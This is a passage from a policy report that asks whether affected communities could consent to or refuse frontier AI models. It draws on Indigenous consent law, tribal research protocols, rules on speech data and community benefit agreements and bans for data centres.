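A company that wants to look for copper there needs an exploration licence. To get one, it must send a proposal to the Land Council, a public body that represents Aboriginal people in the region. The council identifies the traditional owners, a descent group with primary spiritual responsibility for the land and a traditional right to forage on it. The council can agree to the licence only if the owners understand the terms and consent as a group. They decide by their traditional process or, if they have none for such questions, by a process they agree on. The federal minister must also consent.

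Under the Act, only the traditional owners can refuse a project, though other Aboriginal communities that it may affect have a right to express their views. Living near the site doesn't determine who has a vote, so an owner who lives in Darwin has one, while a family that has lived nearby for decades may have none.

If the owners refuse, the company normally has to wait five years before applying again. The pause keeps the company from wearing them down with repeated requests, and lets later leaders reconsider. For a frontier AI model, a five-year pause would in practice be a permanent refusal, because the model would be obsolete by the end of it, whereas copper would still be in the ground.

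If the owners agree to exploration, they lose the power to refuse a mine. The company must still negotiate the terms of mining with the Land Council, but an arbitrator can settle them if the two sides disagree. This protects the company from spending millions on exploration and then finding that it cannot mine. But the owners have to decide about a mine before anyone knows what is in the ground or how large the mine would be. The Expert Mechanism requires consent to each phase, so by that standard the statute falls short of FPIC, even though its veto is unusually firm.

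A community deciding on AI would face a similar difficulty if agreeing to a pilot meant agreeing to everything that followed. In the hospital chain example, the county would have to accept or reject the system before seeing how many errors it made for local patients. A second decision after the pilot would be fairer to the county, but the vendor would risk paying for a pilot of a system the county then rejected.

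The override is narrow and public. The Governor-General, acting on the government's advice, can proclaim that the national interest requires a licence. No government did so in the Act's first forty years, perhaps partly because a proclamation forces ministers to openly overrule a named group of people. But Parliament had already removed one of the hardest cases by exempting the Ranger uranium project from the veto when it passed the Act. The unused override is therefore weak evidence that governments will respect a refusal when a great deal is at stake. An AI law could likewise grant communities a veto but exempt the models that matter most.

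Traditional owners have turned down some exploration proposals and accepted others, including through agreements that allowed gold mining in the Tanami Desert. The number of refusals is a poor measure of the veto's value to them, because companies may not apply where they expect a refusal, and owners who can refuse can get better terms when they agree.

### Why Indigenous peoples have this right

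A town of non-Aboriginal Australians next to the same copper deposit would have no such veto. The difference rests mainly on two claims.

The first is self-determination. Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the present states existed, and the Expert Mechanism maintains that they have always had the power to make binding agreements with other governments. It cites Treaty No. 6 of 1876, between the British Crown and the Cree and other nations, which referred to those nations' consent. On this view, a people that refuses consent is acting as one government dealing with another, rather than as a minority trying to overrule the majority.

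The second is title to land. If a people owned its territory under its own law before the state arrived, the state cannot simply give a company permission to dig there. Some scholars the Expert Mechanism cites trace FPIC to this principle. The right is also a remedy for discrimination, since colonial governments took land on the theory that Indigenous peoples were too inferior to own it.

A people need not be the first inhabitants of a place to have consultation or consent rights. The slave trade brought the Saramaka's ancestors to Suriname, and Convention 169 covers "tribal peoples" who live at least partly by their own customs or under special laws. But the Saramaka had their own institutions and a territory they had long occupied, and most groups that a frontier model affects have neither.

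The general public can claim self-determination in one sense, because international law grants it to all peoples. If Kenyans objected to an American model, they could exercise that right through their government, which could ban the model in Kenya. This supports national authority over AI, but it does not give a veto to a town, a trade union or a patients' association, or to the users of a chatbot, who are not a self-governing people.

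Affected communities would find it even harder to claim title. Neighbours of a data centre own their homes, but usually not the site. People whose writing trained a model have a better argument, since the company used something of theirs. But writers generally hold copyright as individuals, and their rights over their own writing don't extend to everything a company does with a model trained on billions of pages. Workers who lose their jobs to the model, or customers of a bank that someone attacks with its help, may suffer far more than the writers, even though the company took nothing they owned.

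These groups may still deserve a power to refuse. The domination argument, that nobody should be at the mercy of a company's discretion, does not require ancestral land or a separate political history. But the groups would have to rely on that argument, and FPIC adds little to it.

### The objection to borrowing the term

Borrowing the term "free, prior and informed consent" (FPIC) could also harm Indigenous peoples, to whom it belongs. If every affected community had a right called FPIC, Indigenous peoples would become one interest group among many. A town whose founders had displaced an Indigenous people could claim the same standing as that people in a dispute over the same land.

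A second worry is that FPIC would become a weaker standard if more groups used it. The Indigenous Peoples Caucus (2025) told a UN forum on business in November that a draft mining industry standard set out a process for FPIC but did not affirm the right to say no. "FPIC without the power to withhold consent is not FPIC," it said. An AI company could similarly hold a few public meetings about a new model and call the result consent.

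The mining case is only indirect evidence for the objection, because the standard that the industry diluted had not been extended beyond Indigenous peoples. Still, advocates of an AI veto would lose little by choosing another name, as the gene drive researchers did. They could copy the useful parts of FPIC, such as early notice, representatives chosen by the community and a new decision at each phase, without claiming a history that most communities do not share.

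### What Indigenous advocates have demanded for AI

Indigenous peoples can invoke free, prior and informed consent for AI in their own right. Most of their demands in 2025 and 2026 concerned data and land, where existing law supports their claims.

*Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, is the fullest statement of how consent applies to data. It calls for collective consent to the collection, use and reuse of Indigenous data, including by generative AI. Some research codes already let communities withdraw data or samples. The study defines Indigenous data as any information that is about Indigenous peoples, comes from them or "may affect" them. The last category is so wide that a company could not tell which parts of a training set needed permission.

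The study also describes harms that control over data would not prevent. Facial recognition systems introduced in New Zealand supermarkets misidentified Māori people. A Māori organisation with full control over Māori data could demand better training data, but it could not necessarily make a supermarket remove its cameras. The study advises states and companies to adhere to FPIC in AI generally, but it does not set out a power to stop a company from releasing a model.

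Delegates at the Expert Mechanism's July 2026 meeting called for data centre projects to comply with FPIC, Mongabay reports. Article 32(2) fits this demand well, because a data centre is a project that uses land and water. The Anacé people of north-eastern Brazil filed a complaint in 2025 against a $10 billion TikTok data centre, saying the authorities had violated their right to consultation. Mongabay found no progress in the case. Communities can also agree to data centres. The Woodland Cree First Nation in Alberta, for example, has announced a 650-megawatt data centre in which it owns 51%.

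Delegates considered it equally important to stop AI from harvesting Indigenous knowledge without consent. Maren Storslett, a member of Norway's Sámi Parliament, went beyond data and land and asked for respect for Indigenous rights "across the entire life of AI systems".

The broadest demand came from Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Chadian activist who took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month. In an interview that Eco-Business republished as *AI governance must respect Indigenous peoples*, she urged leaders not to let any AI system, policy or infrastructure project affecting Indigenous peoples proceed without their free, prior and informed consent. Read literally, this covers the worldwide release of any frontier model, since such a model affects everyone, including Indigenous peoples. But the stages she listed were mining, data centres, the collection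 of knowledge and "the deployment of AI tools in communities". A people could refuse a tool in its own schools or clinics without blocking its use elsewhere.

A 2026 article in the magazine UN Chronicle, written in its authors' own names, takes a similar position. It calls for consent to be built into the design, deployment, evaluation and revision of AI. It also proposes giving Indigenous people seats on the bodies that decide which kinds of AI are acceptable "in Indigenous contexts", a phrase that again suggests local use.

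Article 19 of the Declaration is one possible basis for Indigenous peoples to claim a say over a model's release. It covers administrative measures that may affect them, and a government licence to release a model could be such a measure. The Expert Mechanism noted in its 2018 study that a measure applying to a whole society can count, since it may affect Indigenous peoples in ways it does not affect others. For example, a model might produce so much false text in a language with 2,000 speakers that learners could no longer find reliable material. The speakers would then have a much stronger claim than they would over a general risk of cyberattacks.

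Even then, they would face the argument over "in order to obtain", and the government might conclude that an honest consultation was enough. If a company needs no licence to release a model, the government makes no decision to which Article 19 could apply. The Working Group expects companies to ensure FPIC is in place wherever their activities may affect Indigenous rights, but a people could enforce this against an AI company only under a national law that required FPIC.

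## Indigenous research protocols: permission, conditions and withdrawal

Indigenous peoples have made consent a routine procedure in research more than in any other field. On the Navajo Nation, for example, a tribal board decides whether a study may begin, whether it may continue after a year and whether the researchers may publish. Communities wanted rules like these partly because researchers with permission for one study had used what they collected in other studies.

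### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai live in the Grand Canyon. In 1989, members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was becoming more common among them. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow. In May 1990 the tribal council authorised research into whether Havasupai genes were linked to diabetes, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. The researchers began taking blood in June.

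The consent form was much broader than the council's permission. Its stated purpose was to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". The university's ethics board had approved work on schizophrenia as well as diabetes, but participants said nobody had made this clear to them, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. The number of people who gave blood is uncertain. *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* gives about 400, all of whom signed the form, while *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines* gives about 100 people in 1990 and 130 over the next few years.

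The team did not find the genetic link to diabetes it was looking for. Researchers then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration, all highly taboo subjects among the Havasupai, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. They also shared samples with colleagues at other institutions.

The tribe found out by accident in March 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, who had given blood, attended a student's presentation of a dissertation that relied on the samples. According to the plaintiffs' *Opening Brief* (2008), the student admitted having no consent from tribal members for that use. The tribe sued in 2004, but a trial court ruled against it over the rules for notifying a public body of a claim, without deciding the question of consent. An appeals court revived the case in an opinion by Johnsen (*220 Ariz. 214*).

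In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, agreeing to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and to work with the tribe on health, education and economic development, as Bloomberg Law's *Settlement Agreement Ends 20-Year Case Over Disputed Use of Tribal Blood Samples* (2010) reported. It also apologised and returned the blood. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the broad form had amounted to valid consent. Markow maintained that she had been doing good science.

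The work had the usual safeguards on paper. An ethics board had approved it, the council had agreed to it and individuals had signed forms. But researchers did not have to go back to the council before starting a study on a new subject. The settlement returned the tribe's blood samples, but could not undo what other scientists had already learned from them.

### Three sets of rules

The San of southern Africa, whom outsiders have studied for centuries, published their own rules for researchers in the *San Code of Research Ethics* (South African San Institute, 2017). In it, they complain of geneticists who avoided San leaders, photographs of breastfeeding mothers, and researchers who broke a promise to show the San their work before publication. The code quotes Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write it, asking researchers to "come through the door, not the window". Under the code,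 researchers go through the San Council, which takes part from the first idea for a study to its publication.

If researchers break the code, the San can refuse to work with their institution again and, in extreme cases, may list them in a published "black book". These sanctions could deter a university that hopes to keep working with the San for decades, but they would do little to deter a company that needs one set of samples. The code contains no explicit right to withdraw from a study. According to TRUST's *The San Code of Research Ethics*, the council also cannot approve work outside South Africa, although many San live in Botswana and Namibia.

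In Canada, universities that want grants from the three federal research agencies must follow a common ethics policy, whose ninth chapter is the Government of Canada's *Research Involving the First Nations, Inuit, and Métis Peoples of Canada* (2022). When a study is likely to affect an Indigenous community's welfare, the researcher must engage the community. If the community has its own government, the researcher must normally submit the proposal to that government for approval. Before recruiting anyone, the researcher and the community should agree in writing on matters such as data handling, benefit sharing and later uses. Each participant must also consent, and neither the community's permission nor the individual's can replace the other.

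The chapter directly addresses what happened to the Havasupai and cites a similar Canadian case, in which Nuu-chah-nulth people in British Columbia gave blood for research on rheumatic disease and later protested against its use in unauthorised genetic research. A researcher who wants to reuse data or samples traceable to a community must now go back to that community, unless an agreement or the original consent already covers the new use. Publicly available information is exempt.

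Communities have less power over publication. If they disagree with a researcher about the findings, the researcher must report the disagreement or let them state their own view, but the chapter denies them "the right to block the publication of findings". It also lets researchers investigate Indigenous governments without the usual engagement with their leaders. Down To Earth's *The San people of southern Africa* criticises research ethics guidelines, including the San Code, as hard to follow in practice and liable to oppress vulnerable groups. The exception for Indigenous governments addresses the second concern. If every request had to go through a community's leaders, for instance, those leaders could block a study of how they treat women.

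The Navajo Nation, in the southwestern United States, has the strictest rules of the three. The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators* divide a study into twelve phases. Researchers first need supporting resolutions from local bodies, such as a school board or a chapter, the Nation's smallest unit of government. They then present the study to the Review Board, which questions them and decides in private. A permit lasts one year, and researchers must ask the Review Board for any extension.

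The board decides separately whether to allow publication. Its members have a month to comment on a manuscript, the researcher revises it, and at least five members other than the chair must vote for the final version. Researchers also certify on the board's *IRB Research Protocol Application* (2018) that all the data they collect belong to the Navajo Nation.

| | San Code | Canada's Chapter 9 | Navajo review board |
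|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The South African San Council | A community body, alongside the university's ethics board | The tribal board, after local resolutions |
| Publication | The council manages this stage too | The community can comment but not block | The board votes on each manuscript |
| New uses of data | No explicit rule | Back to the community, with exceptions | The Nation owns the data |
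| Ending a study | No explicit rule | Depends on the research agreement | The permit lapses unless the board renews it |
| What backs the rules | Refusal of future access; bad publicity | Research funding | Tribal law and control of the territory |

The board can end a study by declining to renew its annual permit, without having to prove that the study has gone wrong or order anyone to stop. This is much like the sunset clauses that Mushkani proposes for cities' AI contracts. A county could license a hospital's AI model in the same way, though the hospital would need a fallback ready each year in case the county refused to renew.

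The power to refuse also gets communities better terms. When Johns Hopkins University proposed to test a children's vaccine, it at first offered the Indian Health Service only the test vaccine for free. According to *Navajo Nation Key Research Requirements*, the Nation negotiated two further years of free vaccine, which saved the health service several hundred thousand dollars. The demand did not stop the trial, and the Nation was bargaining for the people the university wanted to test the vaccine on, though a developer might call this a holdout.

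These rules would cover only some uses of AI. The Navajo board reviews research within the Nation's territory. If a hospital there wanted to study how well a model diagnosed its patients, the board could limit the study to a year and claim the data. If the hospital bought the same model as ordinary software, the board might never review the purchase. Canada's rules apply to universities that take agency grants, but not to AI companies that fund their own work.

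### The Navajo moratorium on genetic research

The Navajo Nation has gone further with genetics by refusing all research in the field. In August 2001 a committee of the Navajo Nation Council told the review board to prohibit genetic studies until the Nation had a policy on them. A formal moratorium followed in 2002 and was to last until the council approved amendments to the research code, according to the history in the council's bill on genetics policy, *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services* (2024).

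Navajo leaders distrusted outside researchers because of past exploitation, and the Nation had few experts of its own who could judge a genetic study. Some objections were religious. *Navajo Nation Key Research Requirements* explains that Changing Woman, a holy figure, created the Navajo, so they already know where they came from. The Havasupai case seems to have strengthened support for the moratorium, although it cannot have been the original cause, since Tilousi did not learn of the misuse until 2003. The delegate who chairs the Nation's genetics working group alluded to the case in a 2026 interview with the Arizona Daily Star.

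The moratorium still appears to be in force, 24 years later, although many Navajo have wanted to replace it. The Navajo Times reported in *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* that leaders, researchers and even medicine men at a 2017 workshop were close to a consensus for allowing the research. The council set up a policy working group in 2018, but the pandemic interrupted its meetings. In 2024 a council committee adopted a policy statement that claims Navajo ownership of everything that results from genetic research on the Nation's people, plants and animals. The 2024 bill extended the working group until the council amends the code and lifts the moratorium.

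Progress since then has been slow. The Navajo Nation Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026) shows that the group was still reviewing policy documents that March, and it lists no names yet for the medicine person and three community representatives. The group met again in May, according to the Navajo Nation Council's *Approved Agenda Regular Meeting* (2026).

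A researcher who studies how genes affect people's response to medicines told Arizona Public Radio (2021) that the work could benefit tribal communities and that other tribes were taking part, but that the moratorium prevented the Navajo Nation from joining. If doctors there choose a worse drug or dose as a result, Navajo patients are harmed, though for most of them, their own government imposed the moratorium and can lift it.

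The moratorium has lasted so long partly because its makers tied its end to a policy that nobody had yet written, so it continues until the drafting is finished. A community that refused an AI system "until we have a policy" could face the same open-ended wait unless it set an expiry date for the refusal.

The moratorium is also limited to research conducted within the Nation, so a Navajo woman in Phoenix can give her DNA to a study there, even though it reveals something about her relatives on the reservation. *Free and prior informed consent and Indigenous data* (2026), a newsletter from the Indigenous technology company Animikii, reports that All of Us, a large US health programme, drew criticism for collecting Native American DNA without consulting tribal leaders.

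### The Saami Council and the SCoPEx balloon

In 2021 an Indigenous organisation objected to an atmospheric experiment that, unlike research on blood or genetic data, used nothing taken from the people objecting. In the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), scientists at Harvard University wanted to study how particles behave in the stratosphere, because a layer of them might cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They planned a first balloon flight that June from a space centre near Kiruna, in northern Sweden. It would test the equipment and release no particles, though a later flight might release a small amount of mineral dust.

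In February the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in Finland, Norway, Russia and Sweden, joined three Swedish environmental groups in a letter to the project's advisory committee. They objected that the project had arranged the flight without talking to the Saami or the Swedish public, and that the prospect of artificial cooling could weaken efforts to cut emissions. They also argued that nobody should develop the technology without a worldwide consensus. At the end of March the Swedish Space Corporation, which runs the launch site, decided not to host the flight. The advisory committee recommended that Harvard postpone it until the project had held discussions in Sweden. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

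The Saami Council did not have a veto. Harvard had appointed the advisory committee, which could only make recommendations. The space corporation could refuse the use of its own site, but it could not stop Harvard from launching elsewhere. Either could have gone ahead despite the Saami objection. The council succeeded by persuading two bodies that had some power, and it might have failed with a less cautious host.

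Its claim to decide is also harder to assess than a village's claim over a mosquito release. A test flight without particles would have had almost no physical effect on Saami land, so the neighbours had little at stake if the objection was to the equipment test. If the objection was to cooling the planet, they had a great deal at stake, because warming already threatens reindeer herding, but so did everyone else. A farmer in Bangladesh who wanted scientists to study every possible protection from extreme heat had no say in whether the balloon flew.

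The Saami Council asked for a wider decision before the research went further, and did not claim to speak for the world itself. But requiring a worldwide consensus would in practice ban the research. The letter's stronger complaint was that the project had left local people out. Harvard could have answered that complaint by consulting them, without giving them power over the whole field. Opponents of a frontier model could similarly persuade a town to refuse a data centre for it, which might delay the model but would give the town no authority over its use elsewhere.

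### Speech data and the limits of withdrawal

Communities have more direct control over AI when a developer needs something those communities hold. The best known example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading Māori phrases, collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and used the recordings to build its own speech recognition system. It turned down outside companies that wanted the data and wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the licence, Te Hiku looks after the recordings but does not own them. Others who want to use them must get permission, stay within the limits of the speakers' consent, and ensure that the benefits return to Māori.

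Such a licence works much like a research protocol, with Te Hiku in the role of the review board. It is effective because Te Hiku holds the recordings, and a developer who has never received them cannot train on them. However, it binds only people who get the data from Te Hiku. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. OpenAI's paper listed 1,381 hours of it as Māori. Some of that may be English that OpenAI's software mislabelled, as the company found in its Welsh data. Te Hiku's staff still objected that a foreign company had built a tool from their language without asking them.

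Withholding the Māori audio would have made Whisper worse at Māori but would hardly have affected its release, since 1,381 hours is about 0.2% of the total. Scarce data gives a community bargaining power over a tool for its own language, but almost none over a general model, which can be built without any one community's contribution. Refusal may also leave speakers with poorer software in their own language unless they can build their own, as Te Hiku did.

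A community has fewer options once a developer has the data. Before training, the developer can delete its copies, much as a laboratory can return blood. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples, so what the model learns from one recording is mixed with what it learns from millions of others. Deleting the recording afterwards does not change the model. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the recording, which for a frontier model could cost about as much as the original training.

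Researchers have developed machine unlearning methods, which take less computation than retraining and adjust a trained model so it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Their success is hard to verify, because a model that no longer reproduces the information may still hold traces of it, and further training can sometimes bring it back. OpenAI published Whisper's weights, so even a perfect method would come too late for existing copies.

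A licence can make withdrawal more realistic by controlling how the developer uses the data. A community could allow its recordings only in an add-on that the developer could delete without retraining the main model. It could also let a model look up documents in an archive that the community runs, and later withdraw access by closing the archive. Animikii describes a prototype, built with the Cheyenne River Sioux, that keeps a permanent record of what a community has agreed to in genomic research. Such a record would help to prove that a developer had broken an agreement, though it could not remove the data from a trained model.

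The Navajo Nation is starting to develop AI policy. The Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Naabik’íyáti’ Committee* (2026), a bill that a delegate introduced in July 2026, proposes an AI policy statement and a working group. A council committee approved the bill, which the Arizona Daily Star reports commits the Nation to defending its intellectual property and traditional knowledge. In November the council was still filling seats on the working group, according to its *Legislation 2026* (2026).

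Hughes (2026), in *AI threat goes beyond just misuse of data*, notes that most tribal AI policies have a similar focus on intellectual property and privacy. The article introduces a radio programme that also covered warnings about AI escaping human control. Owning its data would not help a tribe stop a model that learned to attack computer networks from other people's code.

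## Community benefit agreements and local refusal of data centres

AI companies need land, power and water as well as data, so a town that controls a good site can bargain with them. Some American towns and counties have negotiated a community benefit agreement (CBA), a contract in which a developer promises a host community benefits and accepts limits on the project, usually in return for the community's support or permission. Hundreds of others have paused or banned data centres.

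### How the bargain works

An early and widely copied community benefit agreement dates from 2001, when developers planned hotels, shops and housing beside the Staples Center, a sports arena in Los Angeles. A coalition of neighbourhood groups and unions agreed not to oppose the project in return for promises on local hiring, living wages, affordable housing and parks. The developers needed city approvals and subsidies, so a long public fight could have cost them a great deal.

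These agreements have since spread to many kinds of project. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* gives the example of Byron, New York, a town of fewer than 3,000 people that will receive almost $25 million over 20 years from a solar farm. In such agreements, a community may promise to write letters of support or not to sue, and the developer takes on duties that a court can enforce.

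Either a coalition or a government may sign the agreement on the community's behalf. WRI's *Powering Progress* calls agreements signed by coalitions private and those signed by governments public. A coalition can usually only delay a project, by filing lawsuits and protesting at hearings. A city may be able to refuse a permit, though Columbia's lawyers warn that if it asks for too much, it could face a claim that it has taken private property without compensation.

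A developer that signs a community benefit agreement pays to avoid delay or refusal. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, argues in *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* that credible opposition gives these negotiations "their teeth". It advises communities to bargain before the developer has its approvals. The payment therefore depends on what delay would cost the developer, which may be far more or far less than the harm to the neighbours.

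### The Lancaster agreement, clause by clause

The best-known data centre agreement comes from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, where Chirisa Technology Parks is developing an "AI Hub" of three buildings on two campuses. The City of Lancaster's draft *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025) is between the city and three companies that own the land. Residents are not a party and cannot enforce it. CoreWeave, the cloud computing company that will be the first tenant, is not a party either.

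| Clause | What the owners promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Term | To be bound for 20 years | Most duties begin only when an owner has its permits and a loan and has started building |
| Money | $10 million for economic development and $10 million for the city's clean energy fund | The instalments depend on two of the three buildings going ahead |
| Noise | No campus will be louder at nearby homes and parks than the quietest hour measured there before construction | After the first tests, the city can demand another only once every two years |
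| Water | Each campus will use at most 20,000 gallons of city water a day | The owners' annual report covers electricity but not water |
| Energy | All electricity will be "derived from" clean sources | Certificates bought anywhere in the United States count |
| Sale | A buyer must take on the seller's obligations | An owner's liability cannot exceed its stake in the property |
| Remedies | The city can go to court if an owner does not fix a breach within 30 to 60 days | For a missed payment with a bank guarantee behind it, the city can only draw on the guarantee |

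Some of these promises are substantial. The city notes in *About the Community Benefits Agreement* that the previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons of water a day. The noise clause also fills a gap in the law, because the city's noise ordinance does not cover industrial noise from fans and generators (Reber, *Data center noise won’t be regulated by Lancaster city ordinances*).

The energy clause is weaker than it looks. An owner satisfies it for the whole 20-year term by showing a ten-year contract for clean electricity before opening a building. If the contract covers only 80% or 60% of the supply, the owner can make a single payment of $2.5 million to $10 million, depending on the campus and the shortfall, and owes nothing further.

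Columbia's lawyers object mainly to vague wording. The owners must "reasonably maximize" the rainwater they capture, make the buildings resilient to climate change "where feasible" and use "good faith efforts" to hire local people. A city would struggle to prove in court that an owner had broken promises like these. The lawyers also complain that the noise clause sets no decibel limit and that two campuses could each comply while being too loud together. These points seem less serious, because engineers will get a decibel figure when they measure the quietest hour, and the campuses are on different sides of the city. The two-year wait between noise tests is a bigger problem for residents if a data centre's fans get louder.

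Lancaster had little bargaining power by the time it negotiated. In February 2025 its zoning officer had advised that existing rules permitted data centres on both sites, and demolition had begun before the agreement was ready. The city's draft *Data Center Zoning Ordinance* (2025) is stricter and would allow data centres only by special exception, in two types of district. The agreement exempts the AI Hub from the stricter rules, although the western campus loses the exemption if its owner does not submit plans within two years. FAS attributes gaps in the agreement, such as the lack of hiring targets or an independent community board, to the city's late start in negotiating.

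Residents had little time to comment. According to Columbia's lawyers, the community group Lancaster Stands Up reported that it received a version of the text only two days before the council voted. By contrast, local business and civic groups had spoken directly with the developer over several weeks, according to a letter of support from the Lancaster Chamber (2025) and three other organisations.

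The city's summary of the agreement lists "discontinuance of operations" as the strongest remedy. The draft's enforcement article does not use that phrase, but it lets the city seek an injunction or any other remedy the law allows. If a campus kept breaking the noise limit, the city could ask a judge to halt operations, but the judge might order quieter fans instead. The city cannot close a campus whose owner keeps its promises, even if residents come to regret the agreement.

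### Ten agreements compared

*Before Breaking Ground*, an FAS guide for local governments, compares Lancaster's agreement with nine others. FAS had to obtain some of the agreements through public records requests. Officials often negotiate under non-disclosure agreements, as FAS explains in *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, so residents may not learn the terms in time to influence them.

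| Place | Main payments to the community | Main tax break for the developer | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | None | Court orders; drawing on a bank guarantee |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million | 70% rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million | Suspend or end the agreement; sue |
| Pima County, Arizona | Projections only | None mentioned | Sue, but not for an order to perform |
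| Marysville, Ohio | About $1.2 million a year in place of taxes | Full property tax exemption for 15 years per building | End the agreement; reclaim taxes if the site closes |
| DeKalb, Illinois | None listed | Half of the city's electricity tax for 20 years | End the agreement; damages; an order to perform |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | None | Fixed payments for missed hiring and tax targets |
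| Festus, Missouri | $45 million, if the developer gets its tax break | 75% to 100% of equipment tax for 25 years | Mediation, then court; end the agreement |
| El Paso, Texas | None listed | City and county incentives worth up to $550 million | End the agreement or cut the incentives |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million | 75% of most equipment tax for 15 years | Extra payments for missed job targets |
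| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | None | Damages, after non-binding arbitration |

None of the remedies FAS describes lets a community shut a data centre because residents have changed their minds. Ending an agreement usually ends the payments or the tax break, but the data centre stays open. Marysville's terms even penalise closure, since the developer may have to repay up to three years of taxes if it stops operating for more than a year. It is unclear how well such terms would work, because several people FAS interviewed had never heard of a data centre closing.

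Some agreements also weaken the community's power to refuse later. In DeKalb, as in Lancaster, the developer is exempt from new local rules. In Frederick County, any new zoning decision that restricts the project automatically puts the county in breach. Residents there had sought a referendum to overturn the data centre zone, but Maryland's Supreme Court blocked it, partly on the ground that voters cannot overturn zoning ordinances. The county then negotiated with a developer whose project it had already approved. According to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026), the developer agreed to build almost 20% less and eventually to cut its use of drinking water by 80%. In return for these concessions and the money, the county gave up most of its freedom to refuse the rest of the project.

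The ten agreements deal more often with money than with the burdens on neighbours. Nine cover taxes, six cover water and five cover noise. FAS counts all ten as executed, though its account suggests St. Louis was still negotiating some terms.

### Towns that refused

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and rejected four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. At least nine of the 41 measures were only advisory. Monterey Park, California, had passed the first ban by popular vote in June, with 86% of voters in support.

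Two of the November measures created something close to the binding veto that advocates want for AI. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or needs over 500,000 gallons of water daily. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires a vote on a proposed data centre site if the project costs more than $450 million. In both places a defined electorate holds the veto and can use it before construction on any grounds.

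Most local restrictions are less final. FAS examined 42 local actions, 33 of them from 2026, and classed 14 as moratoria. Councils usually explained that their zoning codes did not mention data centres and that they needed time to write rules. Chang (2026) adds in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that communities used the pauses partly to negotiate benefits.

Estimates of how many places have acted vary. Chang's figure covers temporary and permanent measures from 2023 to June 2026. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions by August. KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gave the highest figure in October. At state level, New York stopped issuing permits for the largest data centres in July, and Texas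 halted new grid connections pending an audit.

Cancelled projects are a better measure of what refusal achieves. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) cites the news site Heatmap, which counted two projects cancelled over local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the investment cancelled that year by the end of September at $260 billion or more, about half of it in the previous three months. About half of the projects that met local opposition during the year were cancelled. In July, for example, the developer of a planned 2,100-acre project near a Civil War battlefield at Manassas, Virginia, abandoned it after protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global.

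Heatmap bases its figures on a continuous survey of public officials, regulatory filings and local media. It thinks the total is probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. Other trackers get different results:

- **Relae**, a climate company, counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports an estimate of $64 billion for the investment halted that quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure.
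- **Data Center Watch** counts delayed projects along with blocked ones. Its *Q1 2026* report lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion. For the second quarter it found 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

All these totals depend on a judgement that opposition caused a cancellation, but a developer facing local opposition may also have failed to find a tenant or a power supply. Even so, trackers with different methods found large losses, and both Heatmap and Relae found a sharp rise. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that developers are fighting back and have already won some victories.

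### A veto over a building

Towns can therefore refuse data centres, and many do. But refusing a data centre does not prevent the company from training an AI model elsewhere and selling it to the town's hospital and schools.

A developer refused by one county can often take the project to the next, where officials may offer a tax break. Cancellation totals do not show how many projects reappear in this way. Some sites are hard to replace, such as Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more than 25 million square feet of operating data centres, partly because companies have laid fibre-optic cables there since the 1990s. But training is easier to move than many other kinds of computing, because no customer is waiting for an immediate reply. It needs a great deal of electricity, but it can be done far from any city.

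The neighbours' interests also differ from those of the people the model affects. FAS found that the main local concerns were noise, water and electricity bills. A developer can address all three with quiet fans, recycled water and its own power supply, and the computers inside could still train a model that helps criminals break into banks. Conversely, a town may refuse a noisy data centre that would have run only harmless software.

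A town could try to bargain over the model itself. FAS suggests that agreements might include terms on AI operations and on where training data comes from, though it says this is not yet common. Lancaster's agreement shows why this would be difficult. The city's contract is with the landowners, who lease a building to CoreWeave, which rents computing power to other companies. A promise about dangerous models would have to appear in each of those contracts to bind the company that trains them. The city would then need experts to check whether the company had kept the promise, whereas the current agreement lets it request a noise test only every two years.

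### Could many refusals slow frontier training?

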